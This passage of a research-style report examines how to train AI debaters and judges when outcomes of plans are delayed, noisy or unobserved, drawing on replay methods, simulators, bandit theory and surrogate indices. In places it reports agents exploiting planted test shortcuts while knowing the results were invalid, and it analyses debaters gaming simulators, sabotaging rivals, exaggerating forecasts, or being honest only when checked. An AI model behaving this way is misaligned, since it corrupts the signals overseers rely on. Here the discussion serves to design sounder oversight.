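Here S is 1 if the software replays the decision and 0 if it doesn't. This has the same form as the doubly robust estimate, so the credit is right on average even when the predictor is wrong. The method sets q higher where the predictor is likely to be wrong, an error would affect training most, and a replay takes little compute. Across 16,000 decisions, q averaged 0.137, or about one decision in seven.

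When replays are rare, each one can cause a large correction. Suppose the predictor gives a decision a credit of 0.1 and q is 0.05, the lowest value Meng and colleagues normally allow. If a replay finds that the agent's action succeeded and the alternative failed, the credit rises to 0.1 + 0.9/0.05, or 18.1. In their data, 1% of the decisions had 26% of the total weight in an update.

The table shows how often the trained agents gave a correct answer with exactly the right support on two sets of questions. Every method could generate the same amount of text in training.

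| Training method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores only, no replay | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| Same access to replays, without the correction | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| Direct replay, using the raw differences | 55.8% | 35.9% |
| Replay with the correction | 56.7% | 36.8% |

The correction improves on the method with the same replay access by 4.19 and 3.86 points. It beats direct replay by less than a point, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from simply comparing real outcomes. The gains also took many updates to build up. Meng and colleagues detected no advantage for the correction after a single update from identical records.

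For the same amount of generated text, the method used about 14% more computing than training without replay. For the same number of ordinary training runs, it used about twice as much. With the largest computing budget on MuSiQue, replaying decisions at a uniform rate did better on average than carefully choosing which ones to replay, though results varied widely between runs.

The method depends heavily on accurate scoring. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training labels, the MuSiQue result fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, almost the same as the uncorrected method's 30.1%. If the firm's check on day 90 were wrong that often, replaying more decisions might not help much.

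Meng and colleagues pick the alternative without looking at the action it will be compared with, because otherwise the standard of comparison would shift with the action. Debaters should likewise submit sealed proposals, since debater B might copy plan A after seeing it. The difference between the plans would then always be zero and would give no information about whether plan A was any good.

Replay also requires restoring the state exactly. Meng and colleagues checked 39,936 restorations and found no mismatches in the parts of the state they examined. They note that live services and irreversible actions would need to be isolated or emulated.

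Restoring a language model can be harder than restoring its tools. Many studies restart a model partway through by feeding it the text so far. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, found that this causes slightly different rounding errors, which can change the next word when two candidates are almost equally likely. Matteson used replays to estimate whether single words in solutions to maths problems had helped or hurt. Even identical replays disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates for which at least one replay had shown an effect. Re-feeding the text raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. The errors mostly cancelled out in averages, and software that always rounds the same way eliminated them. A firm with ordinary software could therefore trust an average over many replays much more than the replay of one debate.

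### Several attempts from one starting point

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models, also compares results from the same starting point, but it restarts only from the beginning of the task. The model attempts one task several times, and each attempt's score counts relative to the group's average. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.375, so each success counts as 0.625 and each failure as −0.375. Running both plans from a debate and comparing them is the smallest possible version of this method, a group of two, in which each plan gets its own score minus the other's, divided by two.

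If a fault can be reset, the firm could hold eight debates about it, run each chosen plan on a separate copy, and give both debaters in each debate a score equal to the chosen plan's result minus the average of all eight. Like a share in the result, this gives both debaters an incentive to get the better plan chosen. It also removes much of the luck of being given an easy or hard fault. A success scores only about 0.1 on an easy fault where plans work 90% of the time, but about 0.6 on a hard fault where they work 40% of the time.

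As with shares, debaters who agree have no reason to argue. The group average also gives every decision in a successful attempt the same credit, including a pointless search or a weak argument. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, GRPO with eight attempts per question reached 49.3% on HotpotQA and 29.5% on MuSiQue. Their own method scored about seven points higher on both, but some of that gain may come from its separate penalties for unsupported claims.

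If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the group provides no signal. When each attempt has a 0.65 chance of success, this happens in about 3% of groups of eight. It happens far more often on very hard tasks, where good plans are hard to find and a debate is most useful.

### Pilots side by side

A firm with 500 similar delivery systems can install plan A on 50 of them and plan B on another 50, chosen at random. The firm sees both results whichever plan the judge picks for the other 400, so debaters can't hide a plan's result by winning or losing the argument. Comparing the two groups shows which plan works better on average, but not which would work better on a particular system.

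The comparison fails if one pilot affects the other. Suppose all the systems share a pool of drivers, and plan A sends its requests for drivers earlier. In the pilots, plan A might work 75% of the time and plan B 55%, partly because plan A takes drivers that plan B needs. If every system used plan A, none would be first in the queue, and the plan might work only 60% of the time, compared with 70% if every system used plan B. The pilots would favour the worse plan. Training on their results would also reward debaters for proposing plans that take resources from neighbouring systems.

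The firm could reduce this problem by giving the same plan to a whole region with its own drivers. But systems in one region tend to succeed or fail together, so if the 100 pilot systems are in ten regions, the firm may learn little more than it would from ten separate trials.

Small pilots also miss problems that appear only at full scale. A supplier might have enough spare parts for 50 systems but not for 500. Small pilots are also likely to miss rare accidents. If a plan wipes the order records of one system in 200, a pilot on 20 systems has a 90% chance of missing the problem, but the firm should expect two or three such accidents across all 500 systems. A critic who warned of this danger would look wrong after most pilots, so the firm shouldn't use a small pilot to score warnings about rare disasters.

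### Learned simulators as stand-ins

When the firm can neither reset a system nor try both plans, it can train a simulator, called a world model, on past records to predict what each plan would do. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses one to judge new AI agents without running them in the real environment.

ADWM, a simulator that learns from recorded runs by other agents, replaces the environment while the agent under test still makes its own decisions. In an online shop, for example, the agent reads a simulated page and chooses what to click, and ADWM generates the next page. It also predicts the reward and when the task ends. ADWM represents each page as a compact set of numbers and generates all the numbers together, starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. This avoids a problem with simulators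 that write a page word by word, where an early mistake can throw off the rest of the page. ADWM's errors can still build up from one page to the next.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested ADWM on four benchmarks: answering questions from several documents, school science experiments, household tasks in a text game, and online shopping. In most tests, they made five versions of an agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They then compared ADWM's ranking of the versions with their real ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

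| Method | Average over six tests | Worst test |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weighting of whole runs | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Predicting future reward at each step (fitted-Q evaluation) | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Outcome model (direct method) | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain weighting of whole runs | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The weighting methods performed poorly because the agents' actions were very different from the recorded ones, with weights spanning up to 30 orders of magnitude. ADWM was the only method with a positive correlation in all six tests. But the results are imprecise because five tests ranked only five versions each and the sixth ranked ten. In ADWM's worst test, the 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00. Self-normalised weighting equalled or beat ADWM in three tests, although Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute those scores to rounding errors.

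Telling a normal agent from one that acts at random is also much easier than telling a repair that works 70% of the time from one that works 60%. The study measures rankings, not the accuracy of the predicted values. A firm needs accurate values if it wants to subtract the rejected plan's value from the chosen plan's.

In ADWM, the agent under test also helps to steer the simulation towards situations that fit its own likely actions. This improved the rankings, but it would be risky in a debate, because a debater with similar influence could steer the simulation towards outcomes that support its case.

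Language models can also simulate a plan by describing what happens after each action. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by giving them the current state of a software environment and the code for an action, then asking for the new state. The models were right at least 99% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. They answered without reasoning first, and the test required an exact match, including details such as timestamps.

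Some of the errors would be hard for a debater or a judge to notice. When an action changed three or more things and the predicted state was wrong, four models still gave exactly the right response to the action in 50% to 64% of cases. Many models also reported no change when an action should have changed many things. A firm using such a simulator to compare a repair with doing nothing would therefore get reliable predictions mainly for the second option.

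### Training against the simulator's mistakes

Simulator errors matter more when the firm trains debaters on the simulator's scores than when it only checks a few finished plans. Suppose the simulator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and debater A tries 100 versions of a repair that each really work 60% of the time. The highest-scoring version will appear to work about 85% of the time, well above plan B's true 70%. Training searches in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever the simulator scores highly.

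Robotics researchers have often met this problem. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls exploiting simulator errors the central risk of training inside a learned environment. *WoVR* (2026) warns that prediction errors accumulate over a simulated run and can mislead training. For text-based agents, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulators that drift away from any real environment when an agent reaches situations missing from the simulator's training data. Debaters would reach such situations whenever they proposed a new type of plan.

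The usual way to correct a simulator is to collect more real data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a system that retrains its simulator on the updated robot's runs, because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the updated robot reaches. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends limiting how far ahead a simulation runs, treating uncertain predictions cautiously and testing the result independently in the real world. The firm can collect real results for repairs that it sometimes carries out, but for a one-off decision it has no new results to correct the simulator.

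Simulators can be useful for training despite their errors. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a simulator on more than ten million recorded interactions with search engines, command lines, phones and other software. They report that agents trained with it improved more than agents trained only in real environments, partly because the simulator could be made to create difficult situations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites a case where agents trained in a simulated office outperformed those trained in the real software. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes robots trained by comparing groups of simulated attempts, as GRPO does with real ones. But researchers could check these agents on real tasks afterwards, and few firms have millions of records of comparable repairs.

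### From replayable tasks to one-off decisions

With tasks that can be replayed, unlike one-off decisions, researchers could train debaters using only the chosen plan's result, then run both plans to see whether the judge had picked the better one. They could also use this experiment to compare each outcome reward with a verdict reward and to check any estimate of the rejected plan's value against its real result. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Canale and Soulis ran this experiment, because their studies involved no debates. Elasky and colleagues studied debates on problems with known answers, but not their use in training.

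A good result would carry over only if the two kinds of decision were similar in relevant ways. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts possible differences into what an agent observes, what it can do, how the world responds and how it is rewarded. A software test could differ from replacing a warehouse in each of these ways. Debaters might read complete logs in the test but only managers' summaries in the real case. Builders adapt a plan as they go, whereas a software patch runs exactly as written. A test that uses recorded orders would miss how customers react to delays. And a program can check whether orders arrive on time, while managers may disagree for years about whether the new warehouse was a success.

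Debaters must also behave the same way whether or not they expect a replay. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading AI agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs, often while recognising that the results were invalid. To test whether debaters have learned to be honest only about plans the firm can replay, researchers could replay some tasks during training and never replay others. They could then run both plans on the second group without warning and check whether the debaters had been less honest there.

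A critic also has to recognise a bad plan before it does damage. Canale and Soulis tested four models on fixing runs that the models knew had failed, and on monitoring the same runs live, when they could replace one action before an irreversible step. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the success rate was 45.2 points when it fixed known failures and 30.6 points when it monitored live. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two tasks. A critic that learns to explain failures from replays therefore needs a separate test of whether it can warn of them in advance.

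Decisions that can be split into pilots fall between software and one-off choices, so they offer an intermediate test of the method. The firm could train debaters on resettable software faults, have them debate repairs for its 500 delivery systems, and pilot both plans to see whether the judge's choices had improved. That would test the method with real customers, engineers and delays. One-off decisions might still differ, since many are unusually large or affect the whole firm at once, which is why they can't be split into pilots.

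## Late and noisy outcomes in debater training

Even when the firm can try both plans, a single result shows little about which is better because it depends so much on luck. When a result takes 90 days to arrive, training has also changed the debaters in the meantime.

### How many results it takes

Suppose the firm installs plan A on some delivery systems and plan B on others, chosen at random. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in success rates, and at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. For each plan, it needs about this many results:

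(1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pB − pA)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a normal distribution that match the 5% and 80% standards. The required number rises steeply as the gap between the plans shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of that gap.

| Chances of success | Results needed for each plan |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 90 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 353 |
| 0.65 and 0.7 | 1,374 |
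| 0.68 and 0.7 | 8,390 |

For chances of 0.6 and 0.7, this is about three times the 120 results each needed to rank them correctly 95% of the time. The stricter test requires more results because it also guards against seeing a difference that isn't there.

The firm therefore needs 706 repairs to compare plans A and B properly. With 50 repairs under way at any time and a 90-day wait for each result, this takes about three and a half years. If the firm tries plan A in only one debate in ten, it needs about 2,070 repairs, which takes about ten years.

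### One result for a whole debate

To improve, a debater needs to learn which of its statements helped, and this is much harder than learning which plan is better. Suppose one statement, a warning about plan A's supplier, raises the chance that the judge picks plan B from 50% to 60%. Plan B works 10 percentage points more often than plan A, so the warning raises the firm's success rate by a tenth of that, or one point. By the same statistical standard, the firm would need about 35,500 debates with the warning and as many without it to detect this effect in the plans' outcomes. It would need only about 385 of each to detect the effect on the verdict. Rewarding the debater for the verdict therefore trains it much faster, but trains it to persuade the judge.

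The judge's choice also explains very little of the variation in results, about 1% of the variance if the judge picks each plan half the time. Suppose half of the firm's repair crews raise a plan's chance of success by 10 percentage points and the other half lower it by 10. The crew then explains about 4% of the variance, and the remaining 95% is luck. Adjusting the reward to account for the crew would remove hardly any of the noise.

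Training methods usually don't try to divide up the credit. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a language model to forecast news events, and apply each forecast's final score to every word of the reasoning behind it. To reduce noise, they use GRPO with four forecasts for each event. One outcome is enough to score all four because the forecasts don't affect the event.

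Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't work when debaters are rewarded by the outcome. Suppose a firm holds four debates about whether to use plan A or plan B for a repair, then carries out plan B. The debates that ended in plan B all earn the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves each with zero. The debates that ended in plan A have no outcome to score, because the firm never carried out plan A.

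### Contests that reward exaggeration

Noise can also give debaters a reason to exaggerate if the firm rewards only the one with the best score. Suppose the firm adds up two debaters' Brier scores over ten repairs and keeps the debater with the better total. Before the last repair, debater A is behind by 0.1. Both debaters believe the repair has a 0.7 chance of working, and debater B will report that number.

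If debater A also forecasts 0.7, it is certain to lose the contest. If it forecasts 0.95 and the repair works, it gains 0.175 on its rival and wins. Exaggerating lowers its expected score by 0.125 but raises its chance of winning from zero to 70%. If debater A were 0.5 behind, even a forecast of 1 would gain it only 0.18. It could win only by predicting that a good repair will probably fail, which would win the contest 30% of the time.

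Rewarding each debater by the margin between the scores, as Hudson's joint scoring rule does, removes this incentive because exaggerating reduces the expected margin. But a firm may unintentionally run a winner-take-all contest by training many versions of a debater and keeping the one with the best record. This will tend to select versions that make bold claims, because their scores vary the most.

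*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in forecasting competitions. In one example, all the forecasts lie close together, but the outcome can fall far to either side of them. If all ten forecasters are honest, each wins 10% of the time. If one of them instead reports a number just above or below all the others, that forecaster wins nearly half the time.

They prove that competition alone doesn't make forecasters dishonest. If the organiser could score forecasts against the underlying truth, such as the repair's real 0.7 chance of success, instead of the observed outcome, honesty would be an equilibrium even if only the best score won. The proof assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the truth, and that each forecaster's beliefs are symmetric around their best estimate, as they are with normal distributions. A second theorem shows that the best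 forecaster is more likely to win when forecasts are scored against a less noisy standard.

Scoring debaters against estimates of each action's chance of success, instead of its actual result, can greatly reduce the number of cases needed to compare them. Suppose two debaters forecast 0.6 and 0.7 for repairs that work 70% of the time. A firm that scores them by squared error against actual results needs about 660 repairs to detect that the second debater is more accurate. With an estimate of each repair's true chance of working, with independent errors of about 10 percentage points, it would need about 31.

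Srinivasan and colleagues propose a scoring method, WOMAC, that gets such an estimate from the other contestants. For each question, it finds the peers who were most accurate on the other questions and scores the forecaster against the average of their forecasts. Averaging roughly the top 5% worked best. The method was tested on old data from two competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, a forecaster's WOMAC score on some questions predicted accuracy on the rest better than the ordinary score did. Old data can't show whether people would have been more honest under the new rule, and the theorem about honesty covers scoring against the truth, not against peers' forecasts.

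The firm has only two debaters. It could sample hundreds of forecasts from copies of one model, but the copies would share the model's mistakes. If they all overrated plan A, a debater who gave the plan's true chance of success would get a poor score. The firm could also score forecasts for rejected plans this way, since the standard for a plan doesn't depend on that plan's own result. But a peer's good record on the plans the firm carried out doesn't prove that the peer is honest about the plans it rejected.

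### Learning while results are outstanding

Theorists measure the harm from delay by regret, which is how much worse a learner does than if it had always chosen the best option. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the increase in regret depends on how many results the learner is waiting for at once.

If each plan's chance of success stays fixed, the extra regret from delay is at most the number of outstanding results for the worse plan times the gap between the plans' chances of success. A firm that starts one repair a day is waiting for 90 results, so the delay causes at most about nine extra failures (90 × 0.1), however many years the firm continues. The firm can stay within this limit by storing results as they arrive and feeding them one at a time to an ordinary learning algorithm, as if each had just happened.

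Choosing whatever currently looks best is riskier when results are late. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, show that such a learner can waste a full delay on each option in turn before its poor results arrive. With ten types of repair, it could waste ten delays, while a learner that rotates among all the options it hasn't ruled out wastes about one.

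If the chances can change in any way, even to thwart the learner, the bounds multiply the regret instead. Joulani and colleagues' method uses 91 copies of a learner, so that each copy sees the result of its last choice before it chooses again. Each copy learns from only one case in 91. If regret normally grows with the square root of the number of cases, the total regret is about 9.5 times as large (√91). Lancewicki and colleagues cite a later bound that would reduce this factor to about seven for two options, ignoring constants.

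A debate has features of both cases, because the repairs don't respond to what debaters learn but the opponent does. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2025) studies two players who learn against each other in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player uses its latest reward as a prediction of the next. The players' strategies settle into the equilibrium when there is no delay, but spiral away from it with a delay of just one round.

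The remedy is to give the latest reward more weight, which cancels out the delay, and to use a much lower learning rate. For a delay of m rounds, the learning rate in the proof is smaller by a factor of (m + 1)(m + 2)/2. If the firm updates its debaters daily, m is 90 and the factor is 4,186. Unlike the firm's debaters, the players in this model also see what each of their options would have earned.

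### Results that arrive selectively or never

The bounds of Joulani and colleagues assume that good and bad results take equally long to arrive. But the firm may notice that a repair has failed on the day it breaks, while it can't call a repair a success until it has lasted 90 days. Suppose the firm starts one plan B repair a day for 100 days, and failures are spread evenly over the 90 days after a repair. By the end, it has seen about 7 successes and 16 failures, a success rate of 30% for a plan that works 70% of the time. Training on these results would discourage both debaters from proposing anything.

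The bias can also go the other way. If customers approve a working repair after 30 days but argue about a failed one until day 90, all the early results will be successes. A firm that compares plans too soon will favour the plan whose failures take longest to emerge. The firm can avoid this by waiting until day 90 to count any result, including those that arrive early.

Lancewicki and colleagues simulated a learner choosing among three options for 60,000 rounds. The best option's successes and the other options' failures arrived 5,000 rounds late. A standard method, which drops options once they look clearly worse, dropped the best one. Their alternative calculates two averages for each option, one counting every missing result as a success and the other counting it as a failure. It drops an option only if its optimistic average is clearly below another option's pessimistic one.

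This kind of problem gets worse when a learner has to generalise from the features of a plan. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) finds that, in this setting, the harm from delays that depend on the result grows with the number of features, while the harm from delays that depend only on the option does not.

Waiting doesn't help if some results never arrive. Suppose the firm records success for 60% of repairs under each plan, failure for 30%, and nothing for the other 10%, perhaps because the customer has moved to another supplier. If all of plan B's missing results are successes and all of plan A's are failures, plan B works 70% of the time and plan A 60%. If the reverse is true, plan A is better. The firm's records would look the same in both cases, no matter how many repairs it did.

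Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, proves that once the missing share is as large as the gap between the options, any method may make mistakes in a fixed proportion of cases. With a smaller missing share, learning is possible but slower. If the share is half the gap, the unavoidable regret in the worst cases is about four times as high. Han's proposed method counts every missing result as a success, so it doesn't need to see any results from the best option.

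The firm's 90-day check also misses some failures, because a repair that breaks on day 91 counts as a success. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) includes a similar cut-off in a model of actions whose rewards arrive only after a delay. A later check would catch more failures but delay every reward further.

### Rewards for arguments that debaters no longer make

If the firm updates its debaters every day, a 90-day result rewards or penalises arguments from 90 updates ago. Debater A may have stopped using those arguments, and the judge who believed them may have learned to spot their flaws. The result is still good evidence about the plan, but a poor guide to how the debater should argue now.

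AI developers face a milder form of this problem, called staleness. To save time, they have some computers write answers while others update the model, so the answers come from a slightly older version. A short lag seems harmless. *DORA* (2026) found no gap in accuracy between answers from the current model and answers one update old on problems of equal difficulty. Across all problems, the current model's answers were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the older ones. Here too, late results looked worse because more of them came from harder problems, which need longer answers that are more likely to finish after an update.

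Longer lags can make training collapse, with a sudden, severe drop in scores. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how many updates passed before the latest version of the model replaced the one writing the answers. The highest safe learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to this number. If this held up to 90 updates, the safe rate there would be less than a fifth of the rate at 16. Lowering the rate can also just postpone the collapse. In runs that failed, halving the rate roughly doubled the time until failure, so a long period of improvement doesn't prove that training is stable.

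The usual correction gives each old answer a weight that depends on how likely the current model is to write it. These weights can become extreme, as they can when evaluating a new debater from old transcripts. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) found that training collapsed at a lag of 10 updates even with capped weights, and attributed this to updates dominated by a few answers. *GAC* (2026) had more success by controlling how closely successive updates align. At a lag of 16, its method averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% without lag. Other corrections scored four to five points lower, and GRPO without correction collapsed at a lag of 32.

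*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that old answers still contain useful information, and that the damage from training on them comes mainly from penalising text the current model is now unlikely to write. A failed repair could easily cause such a penalty if the debater who argued for it has since stopped making that argument. The firm could probably skip these penalties with little harm to training, because the debater has already changed its behaviour.

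In these experiments, a program could check each answer immediately, and a correct answer stayed correct. A debater's reward also depended on the judge and opponent it faced at the time, and reweighting its own words doesn't correct for changes in either. The firm could avoid the problem by freezing the debaters and the judge until all of a batch's results are in. With a 90-day wait, that would allow only four updates a year.

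### Early signs in place of late results

The firm could instead reward debaters for something it can measure sooner, such as whether the backlog of orders has cleared by day 7. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, calls such a measure a proxy metric. A surrogate index predicts the long-term result from one or more proxies and other facts about the case. In the simplest version, the firm multiplies the early effect by a conversion factor.

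*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the version developed by Athey and colleagues. From old repairs, the firm estimates

μ(s, x) = the average 90-day result when the early signs are s and the delivery system's features are x

It then averages μ over the new repairs made under each plan. This gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- Nothing unrecorded influenced both which plan a system got and how the repair went.
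- The early signs carry the plan's whole effect, so once the firm knows s and x, knowing the plan wouldn't improve its prediction.
- The link between early signs and final results is the same for old and new repairs.

The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose that in the firm's old records, 80% of repairs that cleared the backlog by day 7 were still working on day 90, compared with 40% of the others. Plan A brings in temporary staff and clears the backlog by day 7 in 90% of cases. Plan B replaces the software, which takes longer to set up, and clears the backlog by then in only 50% of cases. The index predicts a success rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 for plan A and 0.60 for plan B. But the temporary staff leave after a month, and the true success rates are 0.6 for plan A and 0.7 for plan B.

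*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an index can mislead even if a change affects the final result only through the early signs. A depot might clear its backlog quickly and do well on day 90 simply because it is well run. The old records would then exaggerate how much clearing the backlog helps. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early signs but makes the final result worse.

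Companies have still found these indices useful. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting based on early revenue alone did not detectably beat existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), based on experiments at Netflix, concludes that running more and shorter tests is probably worth the loss of reliability. It also warns that early and late effects can differ because of novelty or clickbait.

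An index's errors matter more in debater training than in an ordinary experiment, because training rewards debaters for finding plans that score well on the index. If the firm gives each debater a share in the predicted result, debater A expects to gain 0.16 from having plan A chosen, whereas it would lose 0.1 with a share in the real result. Training on the predicted result would therefore favour temporary fixes. As these spread, the index would become less accurate, because it relies on old records in which quick improvements usually lasted. The firm could refit the index on new 90-day results, but by then the debaters would have had a quarter to exploit the error.

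*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) reports a similar result in a simulated food wholesaler that an AI agent runs for 90 days. Training the agent on daily measures of how well it restocked single items raised those measures but lowered the 90-day profit. The measures didn't account for how one day's orders affect later days through delivery fees, ageing stock and the cash left to spend.

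The firm could give the reward in two stages, with the predicted result on day 7 and the difference between the real and predicted results on day 90. The two rewards add up to the real result, so on day 90 debater A would lose, on average, the 0.16 by which the index had overrated its plan. But this correction would come 90 days late, with all the problems of staleness.

### Language models trained on delayed results

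Several recent experiments show that language models can learn from noisy real-world outcomes, at least when they only make forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market. The model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, and its bets returned more than 10% in a trading simulation.

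*Future-as-Label* used 5,120 past events that were too recent to appear in Qwen3-32B's earlier training data. The model received only news from before each forecast date. The table shows the results on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Here the Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies.

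| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model, without this training | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Before training, the model was barely better than always answering 50%, so it had plenty of room to improve. Using past events also avoided the wait for outcomes. Training took 160 updates, each based on 32 events. With a 90-day wait for new results at each update, it would have taken 39 years.

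In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to forecast future events. Each evening, the models searched the web and forecast 500 events due the next day. The system stored their searches and reasoning, looked up the outcomes a day later, then updated the models. Over eight days, accuracy and calibration generally improved.

But even with a one-day delay, the system discarded an average of 35.65% of questions because their outcomes were unavailable when it looked them up. This is harmless only if the missing outcomes are similar to the observed ones. Similar losses could also hide which of the firm's two plans was better, since the share discarded is more than three times the 10-point gap between the plans. Han and colleagues name longer delays as an open problem.

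None of these forecasts affected the event later used to score it. The simulated wholesaler is closer to the firm's situation, because the agent's own decisions affect its later results. If it delivers too little, customers order less a few weeks later. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 simulated quarters in which nine leading models had customers who reacted this way. The models connected falling orders to their own short deliveries in only 69 quarters, and protected all their customers within three days of noticing in only 12.

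Qwen3.8-27B trained on saved games restored from between day 60 and day 85, playing each one to the end four times. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. Using profit in dollars as the reward worked less well, because the huge penalty for a crash made mediocre attempts look good. Under the dollar reward, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the 0-or-1 reward.

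A reward for beating a threshold can encourage gambling, as a winner-take-all contest does, because once an attempt is behind, doing even worse doesn't lower its reward. The simulator reduces the role of luck by repeating the same random events in every attempt, which the firm can't do with real repairs.

On a business it hadn't seen in training, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained one. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so 12 test quarters for each model weren't enough to show that training had reduced losses. The change in behaviour was clearer, with the untrained model withdrawing protection from customers 5.8 times a quarter and the trained one only once.

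## Training on the judge's verdict and using outcomes to correct the judge

The firm can reward the debaters based on the judge's verdict as soon as the judge decides, then use the day-90 result to check and retrain the judge. That result is too late and noisy to identify which sentence a debater should change, but it can show whether the judge's estimates are accurate.

### How the loop works

1. The debaters argue. The judge reads the transcript, estimates each plan's chance of success and picks a plan.
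2. The firm rewards the debaters for the verdict alone and updates them the same day.
3. The firm carries out the chosen plan. It stores the transcript, the judge's estimates and the odds of any random draw.
4. On day 90, the firm adds the result to the stored case.
5. Every quarter, the firm compares the judge's estimates with the results and trains a new judge to predict results from transcripts.
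6. The firm tests the new judge on cases it held back. If the new judge predicts better, it replaces the old one, and the debaters start training against it.

This removes the delay from the debaters' training, because each reward is for an argument the debater has just made to the current judge. It also removes the incentive to sabotage the other debater's plan. Once the judge has picked plan B, debater A's reward is the same whether or not the plan works. A debater whose proposed repair is unlikely to work also no longer gains by losing the argument.

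Checking the judge also takes fewer results than comparing two plans. Suppose the judge gives plan A a 0.8 chance of working when the true chance is 0.6. By the same statistical standard as before, detecting this error takes about 36 results, while detecting the difference between plans A and B takes 353 results for each plan. If the judge's estimate were 0.7 instead, detecting the error would take about 172 results.

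But the judge still learns only from chosen plans. Suppose plan A succeeds in 60% of repairs and plan B in 70%. If the judge rates plan A at 0.8 and plan B at 0.7, it picks plan A, the results reveal the overestimate, and the retrained judge switches to plan B. If it rates plan A at 0.6 and plan B at 0.5, it also picks plan A, but the results match its estimate, so it passes every audit while the firm loses ten successes in every 100 repairs. To detect this error, the firm would need about 47 trials of plan B, or 470 debates if it tries plan B at random in one debate out of ten. It can also use those trials to compare judges, weighting each trial by its odds of being chosen. Without the trials, corrections based on visible failures will only make the judge more cautious.

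If the firm rewarded the judge for the accuracy of its estimate for the plan it picked, the judge would favour predictable plans, as a forecaster would. Training on stored cases avoids this because the choice of plan is already fixed, so only the estimate can improve.

### Debaters trained against a fixed judge

The loop depends on how well debaters learn from verdicts alone. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the fullest test so far. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model wrote a solution as the proposer and argued against it as the critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. Its eight votes on each final answer determined how the proposer and the critic split the reward.

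The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them in this run only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same judge but no critic, and separately with rewards based on the true answers.

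| Training reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after hearing a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict and training on the truth. The gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

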